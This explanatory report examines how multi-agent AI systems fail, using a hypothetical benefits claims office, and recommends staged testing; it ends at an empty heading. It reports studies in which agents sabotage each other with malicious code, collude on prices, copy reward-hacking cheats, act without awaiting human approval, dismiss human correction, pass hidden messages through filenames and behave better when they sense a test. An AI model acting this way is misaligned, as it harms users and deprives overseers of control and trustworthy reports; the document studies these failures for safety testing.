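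Whether a team did better than a single agent depended mostly on the task. On financial analysis, a coordinated team succeeded 63% of the time and a single agent 35%, a relative improvement of 81%. One agent could read the company's filings while another followed the news and a third looked at its operations. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Making an object took a few steps in a fixed order, and teams used up their budget on messages about steps that one agent could have just taken. Across all the benchmarks, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent on average.

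The most robust pattern was that extra agents tended to help less, or do harm, once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. A claims office is unlikely to consider an agent below that level, so it should doubt that adding more agents will improve accuracy. But the fixed budget put teams at a disadvantage because each agent had less room to reason, and an office that uses more computing might get better results. The models are also about a year old or more, and two of the benchmarks had only 20 tasks per combination.

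Dividing a claim among five agents doesn't provide backup either. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) notes that agents working on different parts of a task add no redundancy, because the result is right only if every part is right. Redundancy requires several agents to do the same part.

### Three reviewers with the same weakness

Suppose the office adds three review agents, each of which misses 10% of wrongful refusals, and a flag from any one of them stops the refusal. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same refusal with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%. (If two of the three had to raise a flag, independent reviewers would let 2.8% through.)

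Now suppose half of each reviewer's misses are shared, because a certain kind of refusal defeats all of them. This is a common-cause failure, in which several components fail together because they share a weakness. Let c be the share of refusals that defeat every reviewer and q the chance that a reviewer misses any other refusal. For n reviewers, the chance that all of them miss is

c + (1 − c)qⁿ.

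Here c is 5%, so q has to be about 5.3% for each reviewer to miss 10% of errors overall. Together, three such reviewers would miss 5.01% of errors, about 50 times the 0.1% that three independent reviewers would miss. A hundred such reviewers would still miss 5%. If the office's agents produced 1,000 wrongful refusals a year, three independent reviewers would let about one through, while these three would let through about 50, which is above the limit of 20.

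There is good evidence that different models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another, compared with 33% and 13% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

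However, unlike the 5% in the example, this 60% measures how often two models agree when both are wrong. The office needs to know how often both are wrong. Two reviewers could fail on exactly the same questions but always choose different wrong answers. Their agreement rate would then be zero, even though having two reviewers gave no protection. If the only choices are "grant" and "refuse", two wrong reviewers always agree, so the rate would be 100% even if they rarely failed together.

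Knowing how often each pair of reviewers fails together isn't enough to work out how often all of them do. Suppose three reviewers check 1,000 wrongful refusals. Each misses 100, and each pair has 50 misses in common. If all three miss the same 50, those refusals get past everyone, but if each pair shares a separate 50, at least one reviewer catches every refusal. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that this holds in general and recommends measuring directly how often every model fails on the same case. All 67 models in the study failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the rate predicted from their pairwise correlations. That is only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

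Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found something similar with nine models from seven families, which had to judge how pairs of sentences were related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With φ at 0.39, nine judges are worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. The items were unusually hard, and people often disagreed about them too, so the closeness of these all-wrong rates to the 5% in the example is a coincidence.

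*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on legal questions, which are closer to the office's work. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. An office could make better use of disagreements by sending a claim to a person whenever one reviewer dissents, although people would then have to check many false alarms.

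Buying reviewers from three different companies also won't help if they all work from the same summary. In the example of the carer, all three would approve the refusal because the summary leaves out the fact that should have prevented it. At least one reviewer needs to start from the claimant's letter.

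## Failures that appear only when agents interact

Interaction failures are hard to find because every agent can pass its own test. Suppose the claims office's document agent takes up to 35 days to confirm a payslip with the employer, and its eligibility agent asks for a new payslip whenever the one it receives is more than 30 days old. Each agent follows a sensible rule, but some claims will go back and forth between the two indefinitely. A blind spot shared by three review agents is easier to find. They will miss the same wrongful refusals even if they never exchange a message, but testing any one of them can reveal the blind spot.

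Anyone who read the two rules side by side could predict this loop. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) reserves the term "emergent behaviour" for behaviour that nobody can deduce from the individual parts. A language model's behaviour isn't written down as a list of rules, so the office mostly has to run its agents together to find out what they will do.

### Counting the possible interactions

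Five agents form 10 pairs and 26 groups of two or more. Each agent can be in or out of a group, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and subtracting the empty group and the five single agents leaves 26. In general, n agents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ − n − 1 groups. Fifty agents form 1,225 pairs and about 1.13 × 10¹⁵ groups. Testing every group at one second each would take more than 35 million years.

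This count overstates the problem when few agents are directly linked. If agents form a chain and each exchanges work only with its neighbours, distant agents can affect each other only through those in between. The groups worth testing are then the connected ones, in which every member can reach every other without going through an agent outside the group.

| Arrangement | Links among 5 agents | Connected groups | Links among 50 agents | Connected groups |
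|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent linked to every other | 10 | 26 | 1,225 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| A chain | 4 | 10 | 49 | 1,225 |
| One coordinator linked to all the rest | 4 | 15 | 49 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ |

The coordinator's output might depend on any combination of reports, so it still has a huge number of groups. However, a tester can study it by feeding it made-up reports, without running the other 49 agents. A count based on an official diagram of who sends messages to whom can also be too low, because agents that share a folder, a job queue or a public price list can affect each other without sending messages.

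Most groups of agents also won't have a failure of their own. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) studied agents that exchanged maintenance and test reports before configuring some software. A rule required them to keep audit logging on, but they turned it off in 503 of 2,400 decisions. Chidichimo removed messages from the conversations and measured how much this weakened the agents' tendency to break the rule.

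In 61% of the 485 violations that qualified for analysis, any one of several messages was enough to support the violation. Only 5% depended on a set of messages that all had to be present, and another 17% depended on a mixture, such as one message plus either of two others. In a second task, closer to the claims office's work, agents could approve refunds or data exports only after a verification desk had confirmed the person's identity. None of their 1,800 decisions broke that rule.

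### Identical agents make identical choices

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with groups of Claude agents. In one, 30 agents started building a computer game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another, agents could make anything impressive, and over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

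A shared name does little harm, but identical choices about a shared resource can stop a system from working. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up small programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one per 20,000 requests. A single agent doing this would probably have got its job through quickly, and a tester might have called it resourceful. The claims office's agents could cause similar trouble if they all queried the tax register at nine every morning.

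Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than this, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude. It still expects them to act much more alike than people would in the same situation.

Similar agents can also stop competing. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price, and instructed each to maximise its own profit. In this kind of game, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so each seller can gain by undercutting the rest. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Anthropic then removed every direct channel, and the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Matching prices doesn't prove that anyone made an agreement, but customers pay the higher price either way. A supervisor who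 only monitored messages between the agents would have missed this price matching.

### A decisive fact that the group ignores

The carer in the earlier example lost her benefit because a summary left out a fact. A group can also go wrong when one member knows the fact and is free to mention it. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, but facts that were each known to only one agent were enough to show that the other was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

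A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Anthropic's Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups running on the other models chose correctly between 17% and 36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Research on human groups has found the same pattern, in which people either never mention what only they know or stop pressing it once the others agree.

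If the office told its agents to give more weight to a lone dissenter, they would ignore fewer decisive facts but believe more lies. Another of Anthropic's experiments shows this danger. An agent had to choose routes using reports from four sources, without being warned that one of them sometimes lied. When that source lied often, the Sonnet models made the right choice only about 62% of the time, compared with about 85% for Mythos 5. The office can partly avoid this tradeoff by having the dissenting agent cite the page in the file where the fact appears, so that the others can check it.

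### Agents with conflicting tasks

Anthropic also tested three copies of the same model on tasks they couldn't all complete. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched each run for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

All the models soon treated interference from the others as deliberate and started to sabotage each other. Agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. Working alone, each agent would have had an ordinary programming job.

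How the conflict ended depended heavily on the model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the successful runs across the models, agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a person to step in.

The 98% is strong evidence that this failure can be reduced, but we can infer little from it about how the agents behaved before the truce. In some runs, Mythos 5 locked the others out before later letting them back in. In several others, the agents held a contest over which language performed best, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. One agent planned to propose measures that looked neutral but would probably favour its own language. The contests ended the fighting, but the agents settled a question that was their users' to decide.

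The claims office could create a similar conflict by telling its payment agent to pay every claim within five days and its fraud agent to hold every suspicious claim until someone clears it. Reading the two instructions together can reveal the contradiction, and takes much less time than a four-hour simulation.

### Cheating that spreads

An agent can also pick up cheating from its teammates. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming task with one faulty test, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions told the agent not to bypass the tests and to report the problem if it couldn't finish. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if its code passed the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

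Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions rather than to interaction. The sentence said that code counted as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team members not given it.

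In the later rounds, 94% of agents who could see a teammate's accepted cheat cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some problems may have been easier to cheat on, which would exaggerate that gap. Better evidence that agents influenced each other comes from experiments in which Vaid controlled what was in the record.

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
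|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

Catching a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. When an AI reviewer checked the work, it approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents learn from the record both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. A rejection tells them that cheating is not allowed, but the working code stays in the record for everyone to read. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

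Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of only six neighbours. Each network had only 768 links out of 32,640 possible pairs, so cheating should have been fairly easy to contain. Vaid planted one agent in each network that cheated in every round. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Some of this cheating may not have been copying, because in a separate experiment agents also cheated more after they saw six honest teammates fail.

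On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends a lot on the task. All the tasks were programming problems, and nobody knows how readily agents would copy a shortcut in benefit decisions. A similar situation could still easily arise at the claims office. If an agent skips a required document and an automatic check still accepts its decision, other agents that can read the log of past decisions learn that they can skip the document too.

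### A group preference that no member has

Groups can develop a bias even when no member starts with one or breaks a rule. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each turn, the program paired two agents at random, and each agent picked a letter from a list. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. The agents could remember their last five turns but didn't know they belonged to a group. With three of the four models, the whole group settled on one letter within about 15 rounds.

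In one version, agents chose between two letters, Q and M. Agents with no memory showed no significant preference between them, so groups should have settled on each letter in about half the games. Instead, they settled on one letter more often than the other, and the same happened with other pairs.

Ashery and colleagues traced the bias to the agents' third turn. After a match, an agent nearly always kept its letter, and after a mismatch it nearly always switched, whichever letter it had chosen. But after two mismatches, agents no longer treated the two letters alike. After one such history, they chose M 84.8% of the time, but after the same history with every M and Q swapped, they chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Small differences like this gave one letter an early lead, which grew as agents tried to match each other.

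Testers can reveal this bias by giving an agent made-up memories, but not by testing it with an empty memory. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured how a model responds to every possible memory in a two-word game, then used the results to simulate groups of any size. Llama 3.1 agents choosing between "straight" and "gay" preferred "straight" individually, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay", so a test of five agents would have led to the wrong conclusion about a group of six.

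Larger groups were easier to predict, even though interaction made single agents a poor guide to the group. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 63% in the smallest groups shown to 100% in the largest. For most pairs of words, all groups above a certain size settled on the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

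These models are old and the choices were arbitrary, whereas a benefit claim has a right answer, and evidence in the file should usually outweigh a slight bias. The bias is more likely to matter where the law leaves room for judgement, such as whether a late form had a "reasonable excuse". Conformity can also affect more than word choices. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that a few stubborn agents can push a population of well-behaved agents past a tipping point, and that the population can stay there after the stubborn agents leave.

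### A document that never existed

The AI Village is a long-running project in which agents from several companies work towards shared goals, using a group chat, email and memory files. It now has 27 agents, which run for eight hours a day. *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an outside observer's account by Kozobarich, describes how the agents once invented a document and spent a day searching for it. When people told them that it didn't exist, the agents treated the correction as gaslighting.

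The agents had logs of their search and of their discussions about whether the document was real. They took this record of the search as evidence that there was something to find. One of them later wrote in a history of the village that the group "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements".

A single model can also invent a document, as Deloitte's fabricated references showed. The group added confirmation, because each agent could point to others who were also looking for it. A project to reduce poverty went wrong in a similar way. The charity Heifer International sent the agents a polite, probably automated rejection of their tool for checking eligibility for benefits. The agents recorded this as a sign of approval, and by the end of the project they were telling other organisations that Heifer was using the tool to check over 100 million people.

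The Village isn't a controlled experiment, and Kozobarich notes that its agents usually accept correction from people. Still, the case suggests that a claims office official who corrects an agent's false belief by chat should also change the memory files, because the message competes with everything in the agents' shared memory.

### Accepting correction alone but not together

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that individually corrigible agents can form a group that is not corrigible.

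They start with one agent, which can act immediately, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. The agent doesn't know how much good its action would do. It has only an estimate μ, with uncertainty σ (the standard deviation of a bell curve). The person knows the true benefit u but makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability

e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1),

where a larger β means more random decisions. Waiting is useful because the person will probably block a harmful action, but the person might also block a good one. Agrawal and colleagues show that the agent does at least as well by waiting as by acting or switching off exactly when

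|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β.

If σ and β are both 1, the agent waits as long as its estimate is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Now suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager oversees both. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so the total benefit is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to bring in 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. Since 0.48 is below the limit of 0.5, each agent would wait for the manager if the other had switched itself off. The table shows what agent 1 and agent 2, in that order, expect from each combination of choices.

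| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 waits, agent 1 does slightly better by acting (0.41) than by waiting (0.39). Once agent 1 acts, agent 2 also does better by acting (0.10) than by waiting (0.03). Both therefore launch their campaigns without approval, although the expected result for each is much better if both wait. Each acts without waiting because the manager might otherwise run only the other's campaign.

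The general condition depends on the difference an agent's action makes once the other has acted. For agent 1, this is

z = (0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂) − u₂ = 0.4(u₁ − u₂).

Its average is 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384 and its variance is 0.32, so the limit for waiting is 0.32/2 = 0.16. Agent 1 won't wait, because the average is well above the limit.

If the benefits of the two actions add up, z equals u₁, the same as when the agent is alone. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, in this case, any number of agents that are corrigible alone stay corrigible together. But even a small departure from addition can make an agent lose its corrigibility. If acting together brings a fixed bonus of 0.15, an agent with an estimate of 0.4 behaves as if its estimate were 0.55 and stops waiting.

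In a simpler example from an earlier version of the paper, two countries' cyber-defence systems each get a payoff of 6 if both wait for approval and 3 if both act. Agrawal and colleagues chose the other payoffs so that each system does best by waiting if the other waits and by acting if the other acts. The outcome therefore depends on what each system predicts the other will do.

The proof shows that such groups can exist, but not that they are common. It assumes that agents calculate their expected payoffs, choose at the same moment and can't communicate. Language models calculate expected payoffs only roughly, if at all. The proof also assumes that an agent can override the person. The claims office can prevent this, whatever the agents prefer, by having its payment software reject any payment that lacks an official's approval.

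### How easily people can limit these failures

The most reassuring results come from *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers tried hard to make bad ideas spread between agents. They put six agents to work on a shared coding project and instructed one to adopt an ideology and pass it on. They refined the instructions over many generations, keeping the versions that spread best. They counted another agent as infected only if its memory file clearly argued for the ideology.

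A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread more widely. Infection rates were low when the first agent could reach only one other agent. Adding a brief warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' standing instructions prevented almost all infections. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

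Anderson suggests in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that these results may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate ideas that would really spread. An agent preaching AI supremacy to programmers is easier to spot than a cheat in a record of accepted work, which looks like a solution.

Warnings also reduced cheating, but their timing mattered. In Vaid's teams, 20% of agents cheated after an honest teammate warned them about a cheat with no label, but 82% did despite the same warning if the record already marked the cheat as accepted. Repeating the warning also helped when the cheat had no label. Without a warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In the large networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

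Another option is to delete the messages that cause agents to make bad decisions. When Chidichimo removed selected messages from the conversations about audit logging and let the agents decide again, violations fell from 98% to 9%. The share of correct decisions about whether to deploy the software rose from 20% to 79%. Where several messages supported the same violation, removing only the most important one left 93% of the violations in place. The method can also undo good decisions. In a game where players try to identify impostors, deleting messages cut correct votes against an impostor from 92% to 54%. Someone therefore has to know which decision is wrong before deleting messages.

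### What better models will and won't fix

Failures that come from misunderstanding other agents seem to decrease as models improve. Among Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 was the best at using a decisive fact, spotting a liar and ending conflicts. Agents have also improved at programming together. Those running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and still combined most of their changes successfully.

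Whether a model copies a cheat seems to depend more on how its developer trained it than on how capable it is. The newer gpt-5.6-luna copied at least as often as the much older gpt-4.1, while Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But neither developer's models are always safer. Vaid cites work by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Training can also replace one interaction failure with another. Anderson recounts that Claude began to lie, form cartels and threaten rivals in a simulated market when Anthropic trained it to resist hostile agents and to run a business, and stopped when Anthropic dropped that training. OpenAI believes that training its agents to work under a coordinator made them more deferential to other agents, which may have contributed to the July 2026 attack by a group of OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face.

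Making agents more capable is least likely to help where each agent is already doing what works best for it. An agent that understands the queue perfectly still gains by asking more often than the others, and one that is better at maximising profit still has no reason to start a price war. Copies of an excellent model still share its mistakes, and Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to share more of their mistakes with each other. In the off-switch game, better knowledge even makes an agent less willing to wait, because a smaller σ narrows the range of estimates for which waiting is the better choice. In these cases the office has to change the rules the agents work under. A limit of one request a minute would have kept the job queue from flooding, whichever model the agents ran on.

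## Testing a group of agents before release

The claims office's document and eligibility agents could each pass every test individually and still send a claim back and forth indefinitely. So the office has to test its five agents together, in the configuration it plans to use, before they decide any real claims. In their 2025 guide, Reid and colleagues recommend four stages: simplified simulations, a closed copy of the real environment, a pilot, and full use with monitoring. Each stage puts the public at slightly more risk than the one before, so the office can find most faults while they are still easy to undo. If two stages give conflicting results, the office should find out why before it continues.

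The table adapts these stages to the claims office and adds the preparation and the insertion of faults as separate steps.

| Step | What the office does | What it must show before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the system | Maps the agents, their links and everything they share | Logs from a trial run contain no link that is missing from the drawing |
| List the faults | Asks how each link could fail | Every fault has a fix, a test or an official who accepts the risk |
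| Simulate | Runs the agents on simplified claims with invented registers | The agents finish ordinary claims, even after small changes to the wording of their instructions |
| Run in a closed environment | Runs the whole system on old claims, with copied registers and no way to send letters or money | The group does at least as well as a single agent, and no action reaches the outside world |
| Insert faults | Breaks one link at a time, then several | Every test reaches its pass mark, and one command stops all the agents |
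| Pilot | Uses the agents on a few real claims, with an official checking each decision | Error rates match those in the closed environment |
| Widen | Adds claims and reduces checking, one at a time | Error rates hold steady after each change |

The stop command needs its own test because shutting down an agent may not stop the others it has launched, as Reid and colleagues warn in their 2026 report.

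### Drawing the system and listing its faults

The drawing should include shared folders, memory files, registers and accounts, and should mark which agents run on the same model. Shared resources are easy to overlook. Anderson describes how the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were supposed to be working independently, used filenames in an internal package manager (a store of software components) as a hidden message board. OpenAI cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set up another. In the UK AISI incident, copies of Mythos 5 in separate test runs coordinated through public code repositories. A drawing of only the intended messages would have shown no links between the agents in either incident. The office can reduce the risk of missing a shared resource by searching the logs of a trial run for every file or account that more than one agent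 used.

For each link or shared resource, the office then asks what would happen if the information were missing, late, wrong or contradictory. Here are some of the faults it might list:

| Link or shared resource | Possible fault | What the tester inserts |
|---|---|---|
| Intake to documents | The summary omits a decisive fact | A summary that doesn't mention the claimant's caring duties |
| Documents to eligibility | Payslips are too old by the time they arrive | A confirmation that takes 35 days |
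| Eligibility to review | The review agent approves a wrongful refusal | A well-written refusal of an eligible person |
| Review to payment | The payment agent obeys an agent that has no authority over payments | A payment request from the intake agent |
| Log of past decisions | Agents copy a shortcut | An accepted decision with a required document missing |
| Tax register | The register is unavailable or contradicts the file | An outage, or two different incomes for one person |

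The office can fix some of these faults without a test, for example by replacing the free-text summary with a form. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a booking agent buys a ticket from the wrong airport when it gets a free-text request, but stops and asks when it gets a form with the airport box empty.

No list of possible failures will be complete. Incident databases offer limited help because they mostly cover harm that has become public, and companies rarely report the subtler failures they find internally.

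### One link, from fault to pass mark

Suppose the office tests the eligibility agent alone and finds that it wrongly refuses one claim in 500, or 400 a year. The office tolerates 20 a year, so the review agent has to catch 95% of the wrongful refusals. To test whether it does, the office takes old claims from eligible people, replaces the eligibility agent's output with a wrongful refusal and lets the rest of the system run as usual. The review agent fails on a claim if the refusal goes out.

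Test results don't carry over perfectly to real use, so Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less like real use. Without a safety factor, 60 varied claims without a miss would be enough, by the 3/n rule, to show with 95% confidence that the review agent misses fewer than 5%. With a factor of five, the agent has to miss fewer than 1% in the test, which requires no misses in 300 claims. The choice of five is a judgement, and the pilot may show that it was too low.

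A review agent that sent back every refusal would also pass the first test. The office therefore needs a second test, in which the agent may send back at most 15 of 300 correct refusals. If the office refuses 200 claims a day, that 5% rate would give officials about ten unnecessary checks daily.

The inserted refusals should resemble the eligibility agent's real mistakes, but real mistakes are hard to collect. If the agent makes a mistake on one claim in 500, it would have to decide about 150,000 claims to make 300. People will have to write most of the refusals, and if they write only about carers, the test will show little about other claimants.

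If the review agent fails, the office can look for the reason by having each agent forecast in one sentence what the others will do, as Reid and colleagues recommend. The eligibility agent might forecast that the review agent will reread the claimant's letter, when it reads only the summary. The office could then give the review agent the letter and repeat the test from the beginning.

A tester can also follow an error after it gets through. In an example from the same guide, a forecasting agent at a factory misreads the figure "105K units". The tester adds up the unnecessary spending on materials, overtime and transport, then times how long a manager takes to trace the problem to that figure. The claims office could similarly count the letters and records affected by one wrongful refusal, and time how long an official takes to trace it to its source.

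### What each tool can and can't find

Reid and colleagues call simulation "the workhorse of pre-deployment testing" for these systems, because an agent's behaviour depends on its earlier messages and actions. Simulation can reveal loops, errors that spread, and problems that begin only above a certain number of agents. It often misses rare failures and can't find a fault that depends on something the designers left out of the simulation. Adding detail helps only up to a point, because the simulation can resemble benefits offices in general and still be wrong about this office.

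Rare failures are easier to find by red teaming, deliberately trying to make the system fail. A red team might give two agents contradictory goals, withhold a fact or add a malfunctioning agent. The results don't show how often a failure will happen in ordinary use, since the team chose the conditions to cause it. The guide recommends that red teams work independently of the developers, because developers have deadlines to meet.

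Logs of messages and actions can help explain a failure. A language model can search them for ignored requests or ambiguous words, but the office first has to compare the model's labels with people's, and repeat the comparison whenever the agents or their tasks change. A message that an agent should have sent but didn't is much harder to spot. Agents' written reasons for their actions can also be wrong.

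Standard benchmarks of a single model's skills can show that an agent is too weak for its role, such as a document agent that misreads tables, but they can't reveal failures that arise when agents interact. A high score in general reasoning also may not predict how well an agent reads payslips.

To find out whether the group is worth having, the office can compare its results with those of one agent, or a team of officials, on the same claims. If the group succeeds on 97% of claims and one agent working alone succeeds on 98%, the group has made the results slightly worse. The comparison won't explain the difference, so the office still needs the logs.

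### What a pilot can show

A pilot with 20 claims a day for three months covers about 1,300 claims. If none ends in a wrongful refusal, the office can be 95% confident only that there would be fewer than about 460 wrongful refusals a year, far above its limit of 20. The pilot is more useful for checking whether the earlier tests were realistic. If the agents referred 2% of claims to an official in the closed environment but refer 6% in the pilot, the real claims or registers probably differ from the copies.

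Reid and colleagues warn that the extra supervision in a pilot can hide coordination problems. An official who checks every claim may add a missing fact or break a loop without realising that the agents would have failed alone. More claims can also cause new problems, such as too many requests to the tax register at once. The office should avoid adding claims and reducing checks in the same week, because it wouldn't know which change had caused a new failure.

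According to Reid and colleagues (2026), many agent systems never get beyond experiments because risk assessors won't approve behaviour they can't list in advance. Widening a system's duties in steps may also help with this problem, as the system would earn wider duties by doing its work well, much like an apprentice. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can hold an agent answerable for its mistakes.

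### Why the results may not carry over to real use

The tested system may not be the one that decides claims. The office can add agents or change how they are connected, and claimants can send their own agents. Testers can use stand-ins for claimants' agents, but they don't know which models or instructions claimants will choose.

Agents also adapt to each other. In another invented example from Reid and colleagues, one agent tries to keep a shop fully stocked while another tries to keep cash free. The cash agent starts requiring approval for orders above $10,000, so the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. A test that ended after the first few orders would miss this workaround.

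Two runs of the same set-up can end differently. *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃* (2026), a Chinese news article by 新智元, reports that conflicts among Anthropic's three programming agents ended in a lockout, a surrender, a truce or no clear result. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, so someone who ran the experiment only five times with that model would have had about a 90% chance of seeing only truces.

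Testers need long runs, as well as many runs, to catch slow failures. According to Reid and colleagues, agents in the AI Village who were searching for a contact list that never existed took an empty file with the list's name as proof that it was real, and kept looking for four days. A tester could place a similar empty file in the claims office's shared folder, but an hour-long run might end before the false belief had spread.

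Recent models may also behave better during a test because they recognise it as one, though the evidence so far comes from single agents. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment using a task that tempts models to cheat. When the task included an extra line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative.

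Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model, found that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company says little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. In a group, one agent that recognised a test might also tell the others.

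### What repetition costs

Suppose each of the five agents takes 20 steps on a claim, and at each step the model reads 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and writes 500. One claim then uses a million tokens of input and 50,000 of output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so each claim costs $8 + $2 = $10.

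| Test | Claims | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One fault, tried on 300 claims | 300 | $3,000 |
| Four faults in each of six places, 300 claims each | 7,200 | $72,000 |
| Every pair of those 24 faults, 300 claims each | 82,800 | $828,000 |
| Ordinary claims, to check the limit of one wrongful refusal in 10,000 | 30,000 | $300,000 |
| 29 simulated months at full volume | 510,400 | $5.1 million |

The office would need 29 months without a slow failure to be 95% confident that such failures occur in fewer than one month in ten, because each month counts as only one trial, however many claims it contains.

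Testing all 24 faults separately costs as much as nine days of normal operation, which seems affordable for a system that decides 200,000 claims a year. Testing them in pairs costs as much as five months, so the office would have to test only the most worrying pairs. The office can save money on tests for slow failures by starting the agents with a month of made-up logs, but these will contain only the problems the testers thought of. A cheaper model would also save money, but the results would apply only if the office used the same model for real claims. These figures leave out the cost of paying people to check the results, and the office would have to repeat at least some of the tests whenever it changed any agent's instructions.

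### What developers publish

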